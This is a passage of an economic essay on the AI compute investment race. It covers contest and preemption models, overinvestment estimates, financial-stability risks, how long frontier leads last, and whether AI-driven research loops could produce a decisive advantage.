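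In the model, spending also depends on the gap between winning and losing. If the winner gets $900 billion and each loser gets $600 billion, the developers are competing for the $300 billion difference. Each then spends about $67 billion, instead of the $200 billion it would spend if losers got nothing.

### Does a bigger rival justify a bigger order?

The raffle model puts a condition on Patel's reply to Amodei. Solving the same equation for x gives the developer's best response to whatever its rivals spend:

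x = √(V × Y) − Y

As rivals spend more, a developer should spend more too, but only until their spending reaches a quarter of the prize's value. Beyond that, it should spend less as they spend more, because the prize becomes too expensive to pursue. With a $900 billion prize, for example, it should spend $200 billion if rivals spend $100 billion, and $225 billion if they spend $225 billion. It should spend only $200 billion if they spend $400 billion, about $135 billion if they spend $600 billion, and nothing if they spend $900 billion.

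Amodei's hypothetical order came to $5 trillion over five years. In a two-developer raffle, matching a rival that had placed this order would be the best response only if winning was worth $20 trillion. If winning was worth less than $5 trillion, the developer should stay out. Patel, who compares the market for AI with the $50 trillion that the world pays in wages each year, might well consider $20 trillion a low estimate. Someone who expects AI profits to be a small fraction of that would conclude that the developer should stay out.

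### If the biggest spender always wins

If the race works like a raffle in which each dollar buys one ticket, a developer that outspends its only rival by 40% has a 58% chance of winning. That figure may be too low if nearly every customer switches to the best model available. Spending 40% more on compute buys only a slightly better model, but a slight advantage could then be enough to win the whole market.

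The extreme case is an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays what they bid and the highest bidder wins for certain. No fixed pair of budgets is stable under these rules. If a rival is spending $200 billion to win a $900 billion prize, the developer can win by spending $201 billion. The rival's best response is then to spend $202 billion. Bids climb until they approach $900 billion and one side would do better to quit. But if it quits, the other side has no reason to spend more than a dollar, so the side that quit would do better to compete again.

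The only stable outcome is for the developers to choose their budgets at random. With two developers, each budget is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $900 billion. A budget of $300 billion then has a one-in-three chance of winning the $900 billion prize, so it breaks even on average, as does every other budget in that range. The developers spend an average of $450 billion each, or $900 billion together, which equals the whole prize and is twice what two developers would spend in the raffle.

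In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) model the race as an all-pay contest, in which losing teams don't recover what they spend. They find that only the most competitive teams take part, and they expect few competitors because the technology is so difficult to build. A weaker team has good reason to stay out, since it would probably spend the money and win nothing.

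*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) reaches a similar result without assuming that the highest bidder always wins. In its model, the financial return on an AI system rises exponentially with the system's skill. Under a wide range of assumptions, each firm invests as much as it can, and for most firms the investment doesn't pay off.

This could undo the diminishing returns that Amodei relies on. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds one point of skill. If each extra point multiplies revenue by ten, revenue grows in step with compute, and the log-linear curve gives a developer no reason to stop. If each point only doubles revenue, the developer has a strong reason to stop. How much it should spend therefore depends on how much each point of skill raises revenue, which the well-known scaling curves don't measure.

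### Buying before a rival does

A race can also lead a developer to buy computing power earlier than it otherwise would, so that a rival doesn't buy first. Acting early for this reason is called preemption. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed it in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), using a model in which two firms can adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time.

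An invented example shows how their argument works. Two developers are deciding when to build a huge data centre. Building second is worth 100, whatever the year. The value of building first depends on the date:

| Year | Value of building first |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 20 |
| 2028 | 100 |
| 2029 | 180 |
| 2030 | 250 |
| 2031 | 300 |

A developer without rivals would wait until 2031. But if its rival plans to build in 2031, the developer can build in 2030 and get 250 instead of 100. The rival would then rather build in 2029, and the developer in 2028. They stop there because neither gains by moving to 2027. The developer that builds first in 2028 gets 100, the same as it would have got by building second, so the fear of being second has removed the entire benefit of being first.

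Each developer in this example has to see what the other is doing and react at once. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if being first brings only a small advantage, both firms may wait and adopt late. As in the earlier examples, whether a developer tries to preempt its rival therefore depends on how much it would lose by coming second.

Uncertainty can also make rivals wait. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (2002), Helen Weeds studied two firms that could each start a research project. The first to succeed would get a patent whose value varied unpredictably, which gave both firms a reason to wait. In some cases each firm still tried to start before the other, but in others both waited longer than a firm with no competitor would have, because each knew that starting would set off a patent race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends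 this kind of model to include a disaster that would hit every competitor, as discussed in *Do models of the race predict less safety?*

A version of Weeds's result appears in the two-developer example. When revenue has a 60% chance of arriving on time, a developer averages 180 if it alone makes the large purchase. If it expects its rival to match it immediately, the large purchase is worth only 150, less than the 160 it would get if both stayed small. It should therefore stay small to avoid prompting its rival to buy large.

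Fear of starting a race is a fragile restraint. A rival can announce a matching data centre in a week but needs a year or two to build it, so the first developer keeps its lead in the meantime. This fear also does nothing to restrain companies already in a race, and by 2026 developers had signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Waiting can still be worthwhile if a rival's purchase reveals something useful. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms release AI systems whose safety is uncertain. First-mover advantages can make firms release too early, but firms may also wait and learn from a rival's release. A developer deciding whether to buy compute could likewise let a rival pay to find out whether a model ten times larger attracts enough customers. This only helps if the developer can still catch up afterward.

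### Buying to keep rivals out

A developer might also buy more computing power than it needs to discourage others. Michael Spence described this strategy in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977). An established firm keeps spare capacity, and newcomers stay away because they know the firm could flood the market if they entered.

Avinash Dixit asked in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980) whether newcomers should believe an established firm's threat to flood the market. Once a newcomer has entered, the established firm might make more money by sharing the market peacefully. If so, spare capacity that it wouldn't use doesn't deter entry. But capacity it has already paid for makes it a tougher competitor, because it can produce more at little extra cost.

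The same reasoning applies to a developer with idle chips on a five-year contract. It owes the money either way, so it gains from serving any customer who pays more than the small additional cost of doing so. A newcomer has to charge enough to cover both that cost and its chips. If the developer could cancel the contract, it might do that instead of competing for customers at low prices, and the newcomer would have less to fear.

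A commitment to buy computing power deters rivals only if they can see it and the buyer can't back out. Compute commitments often fall short on one of these conditions. Most of Anthropic's are hard to escape, but outsiders learned their full size only when the company prepared to list its shares. Big publicly announced deals are easy to see, but they can shrink. According to Goswami, Nvidia said in September 2025 that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and later reports put the figure at $30 billion. Many long data-centre leases contain exit clauses, and the terms are typically poorly disclosed, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026*.

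The chemicals company DuPont tried this strategy in the 1970s with titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint and paper. Pankaj Ghemawat studied the attempt in *Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry* (1984). DuPont had a process that could use cheaper ore, and tighter pollution rules were raising its competitors' costs. DuPont planned to build enough capacity to serve most of the growth in demand, which would have raised its share of the American market from about 30% to well over half by the mid-1980s.

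The plan only partly worked. Kerr-McGee, a competitor, went ahead with its own plant. Demand then grew more slowly than DuPont had forecast, and DuPont postponed some of its expansion. DuPont gained market share, but its lower costs would probably have brought it some of that anyway, so the case is weak evidence that capacity alone keeps rivals out.

DuPont could slow down because much of its planned capacity was still unbuilt. A developer that has signed contracts it can't cancel is more convincing to its rivals than DuPont was, but it would also suffer more from the same forecasting mistake.

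Unlike building a pigment plant, reserving chips and power when they are scarce leaves less for competitors. This helps the buyer even if the purchase is secret and intimidates nobody. It also gives other developers a reason to reserve supplies before they need them. The BIS warns that shortages may increase overinvestment as firms lock in capacity with long contracts, which leave them exposed if demand is lower than expected.

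### How much does a race waste?

In the raffle and the auction, the prize is fixed, so almost all the spending is waste. In reality, more compute also produces better models and serves more customers. In *The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper published in July, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) tries to separate useful spending from the excess.

His model is a contest that unfolds over time, in which firms compete for a few dominant positions. Unlike the raffle, it lets firms commit early to gain a head start, and pay with debt or with money from companies that hold stakes in each other. It also assumes that AI hardware is specialised, so firms that have to sell it in a bust get poor prices. *The AI investment race* sets the model's numbers using company accounts and disclosed deals.

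In the conservative baseline, firms therefore invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, which is the amount that the technology's benefits to society would justify. The figure rises to around three times where demand is less elastic, so that customers buy little more when prices fall.

Elasticity probably matters because it determines what the extra capacity is worth. Suppose the industry supplies 10% more AI services. If it can sell them by cutting prices 5%, customers spend about 4.5% more in total. If it has to cut prices 20%, they spend 12% less, a sign that they place little value on the addition. A firm may still want the extra capacity because it improves its chance of a dominant position, even though that gain comes from its rivals.

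A ratio of 1.5 means that a third of the investment is excess, and a ratio of three means that two-thirds is. The five biggest builders were forecast to spend $755 billion in 2026. Applying these ratios to that total would put the efficient amount at about $500 billion or $250 billion, respectively. These figures are only illustrative, since some of that money has nothing to do with AI. Even at the higher ratio, a very large amount of investment would be worthwhile.

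The estimate depends on the assumption that a few winners will take most of the market. Real accounts and deals help to set the size of the effect, but they can't show that the industry will turn out this way. Many people expect it to. An opinion article in Mint, for example, argues that economies of scale and network effects will leave room for no more than two or three successful firms. If many developers can prosper at the same time, the race produces less waste.

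The BIS used the same model in its June annual report. The report compares a future in which AI delivers the expected revenue with one in which its productivity falls by half and some of the financing between firms unwinds. It then subtracts investment and debt payments from the industry's revenue. As competition pushes investment up, the surplus shrinks, and in adverse scenarios it can turn negative. The industry would then have spent more than it got back, even if one or two firms had made large profits.

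### How a race makes a bust more likely

In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, larger booms end in deeper busts, and the rush to commit early makes a bust more likely. A firm that commits early gives up the chance to order less if the news is bad, and it then needs AI to do well just to pay its bills. In the model, only a strong improvement in productivity can sustain the boom.

A firm that has borrowed may have to sell chips in a bad year to repay its lenders, just when its rivals are selling too, while a firm that has spent its own profits can absorb the loss. In the model, losses from these forced sales grow with debt. Bonds have been the main source of outside money for the big technology companies, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Funds that lend directly to companies have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of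 their portfolios, according to the BIS annual report.

In circular financing, a chip maker or cloud company buys a stake in a developer, and the developer commits to buying chips or computing power from that investor. Nvidia's agreement with OpenAI worked this way. According to Goswami, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, acknowledged at the time that most of the money would go back to Nvidia.

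Deals in which a supplier invests in its own customer can make sense, because the supplier may understand what the customer is building better than other investors do. But they concentrate risk. If a supplier invests $10 billion in a developer that spends the money on the supplier's chips, the supplier reports $10 billion of sales and also owns a stake in the developer. If the developer then fails to attract customers, the supplier loses future orders and much of the value of its stake at the same time. Anyone who lent to the supplier because its sales were growing is then less likely to be repaid.

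*The AI investment race* traces such links through the industry and finds that one firm's failure could spread to others, especially in a more concentrated network. The speed of that spread is uncertain. In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate. By June, the BIS official Zhang Tao was warning that a correction could unwind "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*. Much of the money comes from hedge funds and private lenders, which regulators watch less closely than banks.

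This danger can make an individual developer less careful, because being careful is worth less when a crash would hurt careful companies as well as reckless ones. In the example with a rival, the small purchase was attractive because it left the developer worth 100 if revenue was late. If the rival's collapse frightened investors away from every AI company, the careful developer might be worth only 50. It should then match its rival's spending if revenue had at least a 17% chance of being on time, down from 29%.

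A possible rescue has a similar effect. If the government or investors rescued the large buyer, leaving it worth 60 after a delay, while the careful developer kept its 100, the chance required would drop to about 14%. In November 2025, Friar said she would like the American government to provide a backstop for data-centre financing. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout the same day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't want government guarantees, according to Goswami.

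The BIS compares the AI boom with the 1830s canal mania, the 1840s British railway mania, the 1920s electrification boom and the 1990s dotcom boom. Each started with a real technological breakthrough, attracted more money than the returns could justify, and ended with a fall in investment and a recession. AI spending is on track to surpass earlier booms, according to Central Banking's *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust*.

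The railways show that a technology can succeed even when its investors do badly. According to Goswami, planned railway investment peaked at about 7% of British GDP. Promoters promised dividends of 10% and investors got about 2%, but by 1850 Britain had 6,000 miles of track. Similarly, at the peak of the dotcom boom, 85–95% of the fibre-optic cable that American telecoms companies had laid was unused, and it later carried the traffic of the consumer internet. We can't work out how likely the AI boom is to end badly from four famous booms that did. Today's biggest spenders also have large profits from other businesses, which many railway and telecoms companies did not.

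Chia Der Jiun, who heads Singapore's central bank, has suggested that the AI race might wind down because somebody wins it, or because investors lose confidence in it and charge more for financing, TechNode Global reports. In the second case, the developers that borrowed most heavily to keep up with their rivals would run short of money first, even if they had the best models.

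## What would the first developer win, and would it last?

Matching a rival's spending makes sense only if a developer that came second would miss most of the prize. That requires a first-mover advantage, which is a gain from arriving first that later arrivals can't fully recover.

A developer could gain a lasting lead in two ways. It could use its early sales to secure the chips, customers and money that its rivals need, or it could use its AI to speed up its own research until nobody can catch up. Leads over the past few years have been short, which is strong evidence against the first route. It is weaker evidence about the second, because AI has only recently begun to do much AI research.

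### When a lead feeds itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, offers a way to tell a temporary lead from one that grows by itself. It models two competing economies, a leader and a follower. The leader starts ahead in the quality of its AI, how widely it uses AI, and the hardware it has to run it. Each lead shrinks as the follower copies and invests, but the leads can also reinforce one another. Wide use gives the leader experience that improves its technology, and better technology is worth using more widely.

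Suppose the technology lead loses a share a of its size each year and gains b for each unit of lead in use. The lead in use loses a share c each year and gains d for each unit of lead in technology. Both leads keep growing if

b × d > a × c

If imitation and investment wear away a fifth of each lead every year, a × c is 0.04. When b and d are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, so the leads fade. When both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than 0.04, and the leads grow by about 10% a year. Sytsma calls the second case a decisive economic advantage because the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time.

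Under this condition, a lead grows if the feedback is strong enough and fades otherwise, regardless of whether the head start is one month or two years.

When hardware limits how much AI the leader can use, the leader has to reinvest its income in chips. Let m measure how strongly a lead in income speeds up the growth of the hardware lead, and let h be the share of the hardware lead that disappears each year. The condition becomes

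b × m > a × (h − m)

If a and h are again both one fifth, b must exceed 0.6 when m is 0.05, but only 0.2 when m is 0.1. Sytsma associates these values of m with an economy that spends roughly 5% or 10% of its GDP on AI infrastructure. Worldwide cloud spending in late 2025 was about 0.4% of GDP. At that level, b would have to be almost 10, but the highest value Sytsma considers is 1. The loop might work better for a frontier developer, which spends a much larger share of its income on compute than any country does, though Sytsma built his model for economies.

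### Chips, customers, data and money

A developer that has reserved scarce chips and power can sell AI that its rivals lack the capacity to run. Some Chinese companies have good models and willing customers but lose sales because they lack compute. Many people who want to use Kimi K3, an advanced model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, are on a waiting list. ByteDance's video-making AI can take ten hours to produce a clip, and some services from Zhipu AI sell out within minutes, according to Mint.

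China's shortage, though, comes largely from American export restrictions, and no developer could create a similar shortage for its rivals just by signing contracts. Moonshot also publishes K3 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. An American cloud company with spare chips could therefore offer K3 even when Moonshot can't.

The first seller has some protection because switching suppliers is difficult. A large company that switches has to repeat the legal review and security checks that slowed it down the first time, and its staff may have built tools around one developer's model. But customers have a growing number of alternatives. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that K3 and GLM 5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, can do many of the programming and agent tasks that took Anthropic's run rate past $65 billion. Individual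 subscribers can leave even more easily. Graylin (2026), in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, describes a rush of paying users from OpenAI to Anthropic in protest at OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon.

Developers also learn from seeing where their models fail and can turn those failures into training exercises. Nobody outside the companies knows how much this helps. Sytsma let b, which measures the effect, range from zero to one because he had no evidence to narrow the range.

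Finally, revenue can pay for compute, which improves the models, which brings in more revenue. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues include this loop in their model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), but point out that developers still get most of their money from investors. A developer that falls behind in sales can therefore keep buying compute as long as investors have confidence in it. If investors lost confidence, a developer with paying customers would have a much bigger advantage over one without.

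### How long leads have lasted

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model has held it for about seven weeks.

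Some of those changes happened when a developer overtook its own model. Globaia counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the lead passed from one lab to another, so companies hold the lead longer than individual models do, but still only briefly. The index only covers models that Epoch AI can score, so a developer that keeps its best model to itself may be further ahead than the index suggests.

Open-weight models give another measure of how fast others catch up. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, by an average of four months on the index. Its earlier estimate was three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags for some skills, including about seven months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (as of September 2026) and 6–7 months for cyber capabilities (as of October).

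A lag of four months means that closed models reached the same score four months earlier, not that the follower will match today's leader in four months. In June 2026, for example, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. That matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). If progress speeds up, a follower can stay four months behind while the capability gap grows much larger.

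### Catching up on a smaller budget

Followers can also catch up cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a result that takes $9 billion of compute today would take $3 billion next year and $1 billion the year after, even if chips don't get cheaper. Other estimates of the yearly improvement go as high as tenfold.

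These savings help a follower match what the leader could do earlier. The leader can use the same methods to move further ahead, so cheaper training doesn't by itself close the gap. But cheaper training does limit how long a developer can charge high prices for any particular capability.

Chinese developers come close to the frontier on much smaller budgets. Mint reports that China's big technology companies will invest less than a tenth as much in data centres in 2026 as their American counterparts. Yet K3, a Chinese model, gets 95% of Fable 5's score on widely used benchmarks and costs 70% less to use. That comparison makes K3 look better than it is if the missing 5% includes the hardest and most valuable tasks, but many customers don't need those.

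The spending gap also makes Chinese developers look more efficient than they are. Land, labour and some equipment are cheaper in China, and some of the work of getting more out of inferior chips may not appear as capital expenditure. American companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more expensive one. Where this happens, the leader pays for part of its rivals' research.

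Distillation is a problem for the whole commercial route. A developer has to sell access to its model to earn money from being first, and anyone with access can collect the model's answers and train another model on them. Keeping the model secret would protect the lead but bring in no revenue.

Having the best model for even a few weeks can still be worth a lot, especially while the market is growing fast. But to keep most of the gain from being first, a developer needs customers to stay after a competitor offers a similar model for less, and so far it has few ways to keep them. The third premise in the argument for spending first, that the first developer to arrive keeps a lasting gain, therefore looks weak for most of the tasks AI can already do.

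### From a lead in time to a lead in capability

The premise looks stronger if AI systems speed up the research that produces better ones, a process called the research feedback loop. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two each frontier lab's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI.

Suppose two identical developers are three months apart. As long as progress is steady, the leader stays three months' work ahead. Now suppose that AI makes research ten times faster once it reaches a certain level of capability. By the time the follower reaches that level, the leader has had three months of research at ten times the old speed, so it is ahead by what used to be 30 months' work.

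A research loop can create an enormous but very brief lead. A follower three months behind will still match the leader's current system in three months, unless the leader uses that time to stop it or to gain some other advantage.

More compute could make the lead last, because experiments use so much of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and the other 90% on experiments. If AI researchers produce more ideas than a developer has chips to test, a developer with twice as many chips can test about twice as many ideas. A shortage of compute would slow progress for every developer but favour the one that had bought the most chips.

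The prospect of AI doing most of the research gives a developer a stronger reason to order compute before a capability is proven than any commercial advantage does. A developer that waits until AI can do this before ordering more chips won't receive them for a year or two, and by then a rival that ordered earlier may be far ahead.

Compute could also protect a leader whose methods leak. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that new methods have helped large training runs more than small ones. They illustrate an extreme version with

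C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. A developer with A and T both at 10 has a capability of 100. If it steals methods worth 100, its capability is still 100, because it lacks the compute to use them. If it also had 100 units of compute, its capability would be 10,000. The real pattern is much less extreme. It may also have arisen because developers with growing budgets looked for methods that suited big budgets, in which case a developer short of compute might find others.

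### When does the loop keep itself going?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an "intelligence explosion". That doesn't follow if each improvement makes the next one harder to find. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the outcome as depending on whether better AI researchers speed research up more than diminishing returns slow it down.

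Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the loop has to be for progress to keep accelerating even if the developer adds no more human researchers or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their simplified model it requires

r × s × k > 1

Here k is how much a 1% improvement in training efficiency raises AI capability, s is how much a 1% rise in capability adds to research effort, and r is how much a 1% increase in research effort eventually adds to efficiency. Their product is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in efficiency eventually raises efficiency further. Progress speeds up if that further gain is more than 1%, and the effect fades if it is less.

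The paper estimates that r is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year. To estimate k, it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. The loop sustains itself only if those seven points triple research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. One point is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

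The best available evidence suggests that the real figure is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's staff later estimated that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, the loop makes research considerably more productive, but its effect is limited. A 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of about 0.56%, and the total effect levels off at around 2.3%.

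Small changes in the assumptions could reverse this result. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the highest estimate, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would amount to only about 4% per point. Research can also speed up by less than the gains workers report, because human labour is only one of its inputs.

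Two researchers who worked on the paper, writing for METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The loop has probably been getting stronger, too, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

### Why acceleration might stop

Even a loop that passed the threshold could run out of things to improve. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each use half of the compute. If AI eliminated the compute needed for the first stage, training would need half as much in total, so its efficiency would only double. Further progress would depend on the second stage, where AI might not help.

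AI agents may also find the easiest improvements first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. The robot saves its owner a lot of work at first but leaves the fruit that is harder to reach.

A developer could also speed up its research without getting much better at anything customers pay for. Progress might be fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and some programming, and slower where answers are harder to check. The developer would then have more efficient models than its rivals but might not earn enough from them to pay for its chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a general one.

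### What developers report about their own research

Anthropic publishes more than any other developer about how much of its research is done by AI. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how chatbots that wrote short pieces of code gave way to agents that write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic released a preview of its programming tool Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also cite its figures from a comparison of decisions about AI research, in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time and Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time.

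Anthropic reported these numbers about itself, and outsiders can't check most of them. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, since an agent can write a lot of code without producing a better model. In a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That finding is also self-reported, but it fits the idea that something other than writing code now limits the research.

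OpenAI's figures show a similar rise in use. Its median researcher spent almost nothing on coding agents in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August, according to a company chart reproduced by Willison (2026). OpenAI also says the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. An accelerating loop would produce figures like these, but both measure inputs to research, not its results. OpenAI could be spending more because agents have become much more useful, or because staff are experimenting with them.

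### How often does a simulated lead become decisive?

Sytsma simulated his model thousands of times with different assumptions. The leader kept pulling away in nearly 80% of runs. Its income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39–62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. Extending the head start from three months to two years made gaps that large more common, but the share of runs in which the lead faded stayed at 20–24%.

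Of the 100-fold gaps, 96% occurred in runs with a research loop strong enough to widen the technology lead without help from sales or hardware. Reinvestment in hardware accounted for almost all the rest. Only two runs produced a 100-fold gap solely through the cycle in which use improves technology and better technology increases use.

A developer can't use these percentages to estimate how likely it is to win a decisive advantage. Sytsma let the research feedback take any value from −0.3 to 0.5 with equal probability. Every positive value makes the technology lead grow on its own, so about five-eighths of his runs assumed a self-reinforcing lead from the start. He set the upper limit partly by assuming that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would survive imitation, but how much would survive is one of the main points in dispute.

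The simulations are more useful for comparing the two routes. Sytsma tested what would happen if the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own, then restricted the leader's access to chips and technology. The toughest restrictions prevented 93% of the 100-fold gaps that arose without a research loop, but only 12% of those that arose with one. Rivals could still respond late to a commercial lead, which might take years to become decisive, but they would have much less time to respond to a strong research lead.

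### Could the first system bring decisive power?

Some people expect the first developer to win far more than sales. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other areas large enough to allow "complete world domination". In this argument, a research loop first turns a lead of a few months into one of many years' work. The leader would then use its AI to build better weapons, break into computer systems or expand its economy, and would make its lead permanent by preventing rivals from finishing their own systems.

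Cunningham and colleagues accept part of this argument. They warn that developers with similar technical skill could end up with very different amounts of power, and ask readers to imagine Anthropic or the American government with capabilities far beyond anyone else's.

If the prize is decisive power, coming second could be worse than going bankrupt. In the earlier example with a rival, a developer needed a 29% chance of revenue arriving on time to justify matching the rival's purchase, assuming that falling behind was worth zero. If the developer values falling behind at −400 because it fears what the winner would do, a 13% chance is enough. A developer with this fear can therefore justify spending that sales forecasts alone would not support.

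But a lead of a few months may be too short to turn better AI into control over other countries. The leader would have to build weapons and factories, and its AI might be far better at mathematics than at operating them. Rival states would also have time to threaten retaliation. Sytsma says even a decisive economic advantage doesn't give the leader the power to coerce others, because that power depends on institutions, deterrence and political choices.

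Theft could shorten the lead further. A trained model is a file, so a thief who copied it would get the result of years of research at once. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and many more to use it for research. Compute is harder to steal than a model, so a lead in compute should last longer than a lead based on secrets.

A developer that did gain military power would also have to deal with its own government. In February 2026 the American government blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" and moved defence work to OpenAI, according to Graylin. A government willing to do that over present-day AI would hardly leave a private company in sole control of a system that could decide a war. It might take over the system, force the company to share it, or restrict its sale. Local opposition can also slow a leader down. Cunningham and colleagues note that at least 20 American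 data-centre projects fell through in the first three months of 2026 after local pushback.

Decisive power might therefore go to a country rather than to the company that paid for the compute. A government could still consider the race worth winning, but the developer's shareholders might get little of the gain.

### Who keeps the gains?

Even without theft or government intervention, much of the value could go to customers. Graylin thinks many executives and investors instead expect the first developer to capture roughly what the world spends each year on white-collar wages, $30 trillion. He cites SpaceX's filing for a stock market listing, in which the company estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion, about 80% of it in business applications. Because the world spends only $5–6 trillion on software and IT, he infers that SpaceX expects most of the rest to come from replacing workers.

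The wages employers pay now can be very different from what they would pay an AI company for the same work. In Graylin's example, AI lets bakeries make ten times as much bread, and competition pushes the price of a $4 loaf towards 40 cents. The same could happen to the price of AI. If two developers can each do a $100,000 job for $5,000 of compute, neither can charge $90,000 for long, because the other would offer to do it for less. Most of the saving would go to the employer, and eventually to the employer's customers.

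Graylin helped study 51 companies that were using AI. The most productive arrangement, in which AI agents worked alone and passed difficult cases to people, brought a median productivity gain of 71%. He argues that this gain goes to the companies using AI rather than to the developers. That is true at current prices, but it doesn't show what a developer could charge without a close rival. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which people said how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that chatbots are worth substantially more to users than developers earn from them.

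Graylin also points to Cisco, which sold the equipment that ran the early internet. Like Britain's railway investors, its shareholders did badly even though the technology succeeded. The shares lost about 86% of their value in the two years after March 2000 and didn't regain their peak until December 2025. This mainly shows the risk of overpaying for shares in a good company and doesn't show that being first is worthless.

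How much the first developer could keep depends on how long it had no close rival. A developer with a seven-week lead would soon have to cut its prices, but one with a lead of several years could charge almost as much as the work its AI did was worth, and use the money to buy compute before its rivals could.

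## Is the race the reason developers spend early?

Being first may be worth less than many executives hope, but they could still be spending early to be first. They could also have more ordinary reasons: customers may have signed contracts for the capacity, existing customers may be waiting for it, investors may be offering money on easy terms, or managers may expect AI to earn good returns.

A company can have several of these reasons for the same compute order. The race is a separate reason only if a company that expected its rivals to buy less compute would also buy less, even with the same customers and financing.

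### What executives have said

On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of under-investing in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of over-investing. He said Alphabet could find other uses for surplus data centres, but would lose much more if it was not at the front.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, told Bloomberg the same month that many companies might be overbuilding, but he thought they were acting rationally because a company that fell behind would be poorly placed for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. In September 2025 he said on the Access podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that spending too little was the greater risk.

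Sam Altman has emphasized customer demand more than the race. In a post on X in November 2025, he put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. He thought OpenAI was more likely to have too little computing power than too much, and said it was already limiting its products because of a shortage.

Pichai now also talks about demand. He attributed the doubling of Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 to enormous demand for its AI infrastructure and services, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026).

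Both motives appear in Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing. The company says customer demand consistently exceeds its available compute. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as also saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop", meaning that its AI improves itself.

Zuckerberg's remarks are the clearest evidence of a race. He admits that the industry may be overbuilding and builds anyway, which optimism about returns alone doesn't explain. Pichai's remark is harder to interpret, because even a company with no rivals could think under-investing was the greater risk if turning customers away cost it more than leaving chips idle. Only his comment about being at the front points to competitors.

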